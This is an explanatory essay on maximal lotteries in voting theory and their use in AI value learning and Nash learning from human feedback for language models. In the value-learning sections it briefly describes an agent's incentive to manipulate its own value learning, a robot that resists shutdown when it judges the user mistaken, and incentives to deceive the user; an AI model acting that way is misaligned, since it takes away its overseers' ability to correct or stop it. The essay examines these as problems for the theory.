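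A commenter posted a proof that used a learning procedure to build a sequence of lottery-lotteries, each responding to all those before it. The commenter planned to show that no challenger beats the limit of the sequence. Garrabrant found an error involving lotteries that give some candidate no chance. The commenter seemed to fix it, but then found a worse problem and withdrew the proof.

The problem was that a sequence of lotteries can do well against a challenger while its limit does worse. Suppose one voter likes only x and another likes only y. The challenger picks z half the time, and otherwise a random mixture of x and y. It faces lotteries that nearly always elect x but leave y a tiny chance. The first voter almost always prefers these lotteries to the challenger's pick. The second prefers them whenever the challenger picks z, because a tiny chance of y is better than none. So they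 win three quarters of the comparisons. As y's chance shrinks to zero, the lotteries approach a limit that elects x for certain, which leaves the second voter indifferent between it and z. If ties count as half, the score drops from 3/4 to 5/8 at the limit.

Another commenter suggested a weaker definition that requires only that no challenger be strictly preferred more than half the time, and sketched a proof that such lottery-lotteries always exist. But if everyone agrees on the best candidate, the weaker definition lets the rule elect somebody else half the time, and Garrabrant thought it too weak.

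### The counterexample

The conjecture is false. A reader wrote the definitions and the theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and AI then found most of the disproof. It uses three candidates and 25 voters with these utilities:

| Number of voters | x | y | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The disproof gives a mixture of five challengers that beats any lottery-lottery. Out of every 136 draws, the mixture picks:

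- z for certain, 57 times
- z, shifted slightly towards the lottery 1/4 x, 1/2 y, 1/4 z, 4 times
- an even draw between x and z, 43 times
- an even draw between x and z, shifted slightly towards z, 26 times
- an even draw between x and y, shifted slightly towards the lottery 1/4 y, 3/4 z, 6 times

The slight shifts break ties in the challenger's favour. If the lottery to beat is z for certain, it ties with the first challenger and loses to the second by seven votes, because the shift wins over 16 of the 25 voters who would otherwise be indifferent and loses the other nine. It beats the third and fourth by one vote each and loses to the fifth by seven. Over 136 draws, z gains 43 + 26 = 69 votes and loses 28 + 42 = 70, so the challenger wins by one vote.

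The same calculation shows that every other lottery also loses by at least one vote if the shifts are small enough. How small they must be depends on the opponent, so the mixture can still be beaten. There is always a better reply with a smaller shift, just as there is always a larger number to name in the game of naming the larger number.

The result also rules out a weaker claim that another commenter had hoped to prove, that some lottery-lotteries come as close to maximal as one likes. One vote in 136 draws among 25 voters is a margin of 1/3,400. For this electorate, a challenger can beat any lottery-lottery by at least that margin, or by one arbitrarily close to it, so the margin can't be brought down to near zero.

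The example relies on voters who are exactly indifferent between some candidates, and on several such ties occurring at the same lotteries. The voters' utilities in Garrabrant's computations have no such coincidences, so the example doesn't settle whether maximal lottery-lotteries exist in cases like those.

As Garrabrant pointed out, the rule can still be used on a grid without proving the conjecture. If all probabilities must be multiples of 1/100, for instance, there is always an answer. But lottery independence no longer follows, because mixing a new lottery candidate with the old ones can produce lotteries that weren't on the grid. Another proposal, in the comments under *Open Problem in Voting Theory*, adds a little random noise to the voters' utilities and tracks the candidates' chances as the noise shrinks. The commenter called the idea raw and could not show that the chances approach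 a single limit. Even with the noise, the payoffs jump where both players choose the same lottery, so existence would still need a careful proof.

### Lorxus's geometric version

In 2024, before the disproof, a mathematician and alignment researcher who writes as Lorxus took another approach in *(Geometrically) Maximal Lottery-Lotteries Exist*. It replaces the majority comparison with a single score for each lottery-lottery, the geometric mean of the voters' expected utilities. With n voters, this is the nth root of the product of their expected utilities, so the score is zero if any voter's expected utility is zero. One lottery-lottery dominates another if its score is at least as high.

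It is then easy to prove that some lottery-lottery has the highest score, because scores can't form a cycle and they change continuously with the probabilities. In the anarchy example, that lottery-lottery gives each voter a one-third chance of leading.

Garrabrant replied that this proves a different result. The lottery with the highest geometric mean is the Nash bargaining solution, a standard way of dividing gains between parties who must all agree, and theorists already knew that it exists. It also doesn't follow majority rule, which the original proposal was meant to improve. If 51% of voters assign utility 1 to *a* and 0 to *b*, and the other 49% do the reverse, the geometric version elects *a* with probability 51%, while a maximal lottery-lottery always elects *a*. Lorxus accepted that the post didn't prove Garrabrant's conjecture.

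One commenter asked whether the second layer of lotteries still had any effect. It doesn't affect the score, because a voter's expected utility depends only on each candidate's overall chance of winning. Another commenter questioned part of the proof in an early version, and Lorxus agreed that its second half didn't hold up and revised the post. The flaw doesn't affect the existence of a best lottery, which requires only that the score be continuous. The best lottery isn't always unique, however. If one voter wants only a, another wants only b, and a compromise candidate gives each of them a utility of 1/2, then electing the compromise candidate scores the same as tossing a coin between a and b.

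The geometric version also depends on where each voter sets zero on their utility scale. In the 51–49 example, suppose the minority report 1/2 for a and 1 for b instead of 0 and 1. Their preferences over lotteries are the same, but a now wins for certain. Voters therefore have a reason to report a utility of zero for whatever they like least.

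## Using the rule when an AI is uncertain about human values

An AI that doesn't know what its user wants can treat the choice of what to do as an election. In *Maximal lotteries for value learning*, the voters are the user's possible utility functions, and each one's vote is weighted by the probability the AI gives it. The candidates are the AI's policies, meaning its possible plans of action.

In the post's example, Ann asks a robot, Bob, to buy her favourite fruit. Bob knows that she likes only apples, only bananas or only oranges, each with probability 1/3, and he can't ask which. He can buy either ten of one fruit or a basket with one of each. He imagines competing with a rival robot in an identical world, where the robot that produces the better outcome for Ann wins and a random draw settles ties. Against ten apples, the basket wins whenever Ann likes bananas or oranges, because one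 piece of fruit she likes is better than none. The basket therefore wins with probability 2/3, as it does against ten bananas or ten oranges, so Bob buys it.

But the basket contains only one piece of fruit that Ann likes, while ten pieces of one kind give her 3.33 on average. This is Garrabrant's anarchy example with ε = 0.1. The three possible Anns are the voters, each option of ten pieces of one kind is a leader, and the basket is anarchy, which is worth a tenth as much to each Ann as ten of her favourite. All three would rather have ten of a randomly chosen fruit. So the post opens by recommending the kind of result that led Garrabrant to revise the rule.

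### Free information never hurts

If Bob could ask Ann, he would buy ten of her favourite. The post generalizes this into a theorem about a switch that Bob can look at for free. Bob knows how likely Ann is to have turned it on under each of her possible utility functions. Let A be a maximal lottery given Bob's beliefs after seeing the switch on, and B a maximal lottery given his beliefs after seeing it off. Then looking at the switch and following A if it is on or B if it is off is a maximal lottery for the whole problem.

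The proof works like the one for consistency, with the switch's two positions in place of the north and south of a city, except that Bob can use a different policy for each position. The combined policy dominates every alternative in each position, and therefore overall.

Suppose Bob can ask only whether Ann likes apples. If she says yes, he buys ten apples. If she says no, the basket ties with ten bananas and with ten oranges, so he can buy the basket. A third of the time, this does better than buying the basket without asking, and it never does worse.

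The theorem addresses a problem that Armstrong described in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (2015): an agent that is still learning its values can have a motive to manipulate the learning. In the "cake or death" example, an agent thinks it equally likely that it should get one point for each cake it bakes or one point for each death it causes. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. If it scores itself by whatever values it ends up with, it has a reason to steer its learning towards death, because three deaths would score three points and one cake would score only one. Under maximal lotteries, the size of the score doesn't matter. Asking first beats guessing when the guess would have been wrong, which is half the time, and ties with it otherwise.

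In a harder version, the agent can bake one cake or cause one death. One task always succeeds and the other, the hard one, succeeds only 10% of the time, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It can learn that the moral task is the hard one. This is bad news and useless by itself, but the agent has no reason to avoid learning it. If the agent might later find out which task is hard, it has a reason to learn both facts, because together they identify the moral task.

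### Manipulation and shutdown

The post uses the user's initial utility function to judge outcomes, so the robot gains nothing by changing her preferences unless she wants them changed. But the robot also ignores any natural change of mind. The post suggests limiting each episode to a few days to keep the mismatch small.

It offers less protection for shutdown. If Ann tries to turn the robot off, the robot may take this as evidence that it is doing harm and let her, but it may also decide that she is mistaken. For example, if she thinks the robot stole her purse when the purse actually fell under the couch, the robot may keep running to help her find it. The post concedes that this could go wrong if the robot is the one who is mistaken, which is when Ann most needs the off switch.

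### When the AI knows what the user wants

An AI using this rule doesn't maximize the user's expected utility, even if it knows the user's utility function. Suppose the user cares only about money, and the choice is between a certain $10 and a 10% chance of $1,000. The rule selects the certain $10 because it does better 90% of the time, although the gamble is worth $100 on average. The rule can also favor the riskier option, as when it picks a 60% chance of $101 over a certain $100.

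Suppose one policy pays the larger sum with probability x, and another pays the smaller sum with an independent probability y. The first does better whenever it pays, which has probability x. The second does better only when it pays and the first doesn't, which has probability y(1 − x). So the rule prefers the first if x > y(1 − x), or

x > y/(y + 1).

The amounts matter only in deciding which sum is larger.

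Halving both chances can reverse the choice. A 60% chance of $101 beats a certain $100, but a 30% chance of $101 loses to a 50% chance of $100, because 0.3 is less than 0.5/1.5. This violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, which says that reducing the chances of two options by the same factor shouldn't change which is better. The post's answer is that the axiom needn't hold here, because the user's utility is only a means to the agent's real goal of winning the game, but while that may make the agent consistent, it doesn't help the user.

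Repeating the gamble helps. Over seven rounds, a robot that always gambles has a 52% chance of winning $1,000 at least once, while a robot that never gambles gets $70. With many rounds, the winning policy approaches the one with the highest expected utility, but this doesn't help with a large decision that comes only once.

The post considers comparing expected utilities instead of outcomes, as Garrabrant's revised rule does, but it isn't clear whose expectations to use. Using the robot's expectations would give it an incentive to delude itself about its plans, and using Ann's would give it an incentive to deceive her.

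### A 51% credence decides everything

Suppose the AI gives 51% credence to one value system and 49% to another. The first system's top-ranked option is then the Condorcet winner, so the AI chooses it with certainty, even if it is a trivial improvement by the first system's standards and a catastrophe by the second's.

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) found the same problem with another voting method. Its simulated agent could divert a runaway trolley from several people towards one bystander. The agent divided its credence between utilitarianism, which counts the people harmed, and a deontological theory, which counts only harm that the agent causes. Each theory had the same budget of votes, and its votes were weighted by the agent's credence in it. In a single decision, a theory's best strategy was always to spend its whole budget on one action, so the theory with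 more credence won no matter how many people were on the track.

The usual defence of voting is that different value systems may have no common scale. If one theory's scores are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", adding them gives the second far too much weight for no moral reason. Rankings avoid this problem, but so does the paper's alternative, variance voting, which still takes some account of the stakes. It divides each theory's scores by how much they typically vary between actions. Under this method, more people on the track do make the agent more likely to divert the trolley. However, adding an option can change which of the existing options wins.

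### Reading human behaviour

A commenter under the post objected that the AI must already know how people's actions reveal their values. The theorem assumes that Bob knows how likely each possible Ann is to turn on the switch. In practice, almost everything a person does is some evidence of what they want, and someone has to specify how the AI should interpret it. Inferring goals from behaviour is called inverse reinforcement learning, and the commenter considers it a large part of the alignment problem.

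The commenter argued that letting the AI work out the interpretation isn't enough, because the AI could understand people without its objective depending on that understanding. Training on an incomplete objective could also produce an interpretation that scores perfectly in training but isn't what people wanted.

An older proposal, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, treats the human and the AI as partners in a game where only the human knows the goal. It answers the commenter's question by assuming that the human plays optimally. The value-learning post rejects this assumption because it implies that people would see through any manipulation, but the post doesn't offer another account of human behaviour. The objection applies to any rule for acting on uncertain values, not just to maximal lotteries, because such a rule takes the AI's probabilities as given.

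### Training a language model on many people's preferences

When an AI serves many people, the voters are real people again. Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to score responses, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that with unlimited comparisons and a flexible enough reward model, these scores rank responses in the same order as the Borda count. RLHF can therefore fail to rank a Condorcet winner first.

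Nash learning from human feedback, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in 2023, does not use the score. A preference model estimates how likely people are to prefer one response to another. Two language models then play the game that Garrabrant used to prove that maximal lotteries exist, with responses as the candidates. Each is trained to produce the response that people are more likely to prefer. In practice, a model usually plays against versions of itself, and training moves it towards the game's equilibrium. A language model gives each possible response a probability, so it is a lottery, and its equilibrium strategy for a prompt is a maximal lottery.

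Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues proved this in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025). Their result also covers people who are indifferent between two responses, if they then pick one at random. In practice, training only approximates the maximal lottery, partly because it usually penalizes the model for moving far from its starting point.

The same paper tested the idea on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. The prompt asked for a favourite colour, and the training data were 2,048 comparisons by simulated voters. The researchers trained one copy with RLHF and another with a self-play method that approximates Nash learning.

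| Simulated voters | RLHF | Self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Almost always red | Almost always blue |
| The same voters, without green | Almost always blue | Almost always blue |
| Three voters in a majority cycle | Always one colour, green in this run | Each colour about a third of the time |

The first two cases match the earlier example of a clone changing the Borda winner. Green is the clone of red, and removing it switches RLHF's answer from red to blue.

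These experiments confirm the theory in a very simple case. There were only three one-word answers, and the self-play method used the voters' preferences directly from the data instead of learning to predict them. The researchers also filled a tenth of each training batch with an even mix of the three colours. Maura-Rivero and colleagues cite two earlier studies of text summarization as more realistic evidence, in which an AI judge preferred the summaries from Nash learning and a related method to those from RLHF.

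### Cycles and near-copies

Majority cycles may matter more for language models than for elections, because a prompt has so many possible responses. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) proved that a reward model can represent a group's majority preferences only if they contain no cycle. They also proved that with at least three judges, the probability of a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Their model draws each person's ranking largely at random, so it probably overstates how often real opinions form cycles. When there are no exact ties, Nash learning without the penalty mixes several responses if and only if there is no Condorcet winner.

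Smith consistency is a broader requirement than the Condorcet criterion. The Smith set is the smallest group of responses that each beat every response outside it, and a Smith-consistent method gives only responses from this set. In *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025) worked out how accurate the preference model must be. To find a Condorcet winner, the model only has to get the direction of each majority right, not its size. To guarantee Smith consistency, its estimates that people prefer a to b and b to a must also add up to one. They found that several preference models in use don't guarantee this.

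Near-copies are another difficulty. Maximal lotteries are immune to exact clones, but Halpern and colleagues note that adding a response almost identical to another can change the lottery, however close the two are. Language models produce many paraphrases, so this limits how much clone independence helps in practice.

### Average welfare

The strongest result in favour of Nash learning concerns average utility. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, studied users whose utilities lie between 0 and 1 and who choose between two responses partly at random. A user picks x over y with probability

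1/(1 + e^(−β(u(x) − u(y)))),

so the larger the difference in utility, the more reliably they pick the better response. The number β measures how reliable their choices are overall. A method's *distortion* is the highest average utility possible divided by the average utility the method achieves, in the worst case.

The distortion of Nash learning is at most

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

If each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a lower distortion. If users pick the worst possible response over the best 1% of the time, β is about 4.6 and the distortion is 2.34, so users get at least 43% of the best possible average. RLHF's worst-case distortion is higher. When training must keep the model close to its starting point, it can grow exponentially with β, and for some ways of choosing which pairs to compare, it has no limit.

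The proof uses the defining property of a maximal lottery. Let U be the average utility of the Nash-trained model and U* the highest possible average.

1. The Nash-trained model wins at least half of its comparisons with any other policy, including the one that achieves U*.
2. Its win rate minus 1/2 is at most β(L · U − ℓ · U*), where L is the slope of the choice curve 1/(1 + e^(−z)) at z = 0, and ℓ is the curve's average slope between 0 and β.
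3. So L · U is at least ℓ · U*, and U*/U is at most L/ℓ, which equals the formula above.

A rule that only counts wins can achieve this because random choices carry information about strength of preference. In the fruit example, suppose ten pieces of a liked fruit are worth 1 and a single piece is worth 0.1. With β at 4.6, someone who doesn't like apples picks the basket over ten apples only 61% of the time, because one piece of fruit is a small gain. Someone who likes apples picks the apples 98% of the time. Overall, the basket gets about 41% of the choices, so it now loses to the apples. As choices become perfectly reliable, this information disappears and the guarantee becomes worthless. The guarantee also assumes that β is the same for everyone.

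### Minorities

A maximal lottery can do well on average and still leave a minority with nothing, because it always sides with a 51% majority. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* that a tiny shift in opinion can therefore completely reverse the model's behaviour when two responses are nearly tied. RLHF has the same weakness without the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Kim and colleagues proved that maximal lotteries can't guarantee a group even a small fixed fraction of its proportional share. They also note that maximal lotteries lack monotonicity, which means a response can become less likely when some people rank it higher.

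Random dictatorship is exactly proportional, but pairwise comparisons don't contain enough information to carry it out. If half the population ranks a, b, c and the other half c, b, a, every pair ties. Every pair also ties if half rank b, a, c and half c, a, b, but random dictatorship would then choose between b and c instead of a and c. Kim and colleagues instead work out which group sizes fit the comparisons and choose a roughly proportional policy, which a setting can move towards the Condorcet winner. Random dictatorship can also lose an arbitrarily large amount of welfare in the worst case, according to *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026), though in four datasets the loss was smaller where majorities were larger.

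*Asymptotic Universal Alignment* (2026) notes that a Nash-trained model guarantees only a 50% win rate against any other policy, and proves that letting each user choose among several responses drawn from it doesn't solve this problem either. If 51% of people prefer one response to all others, every draw gives that same response.

A model that has information about its users can give different people different answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that Nash learning's welfare guarantee covers the whole population but not groups within it. Their method extends the same guarantee to every group on a list fixed in advance, even if the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. The worst-off group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with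 1.28 under Nash learning, so that group got about 93% of the welfare its own best fixed lottery would give, instead of 78%.
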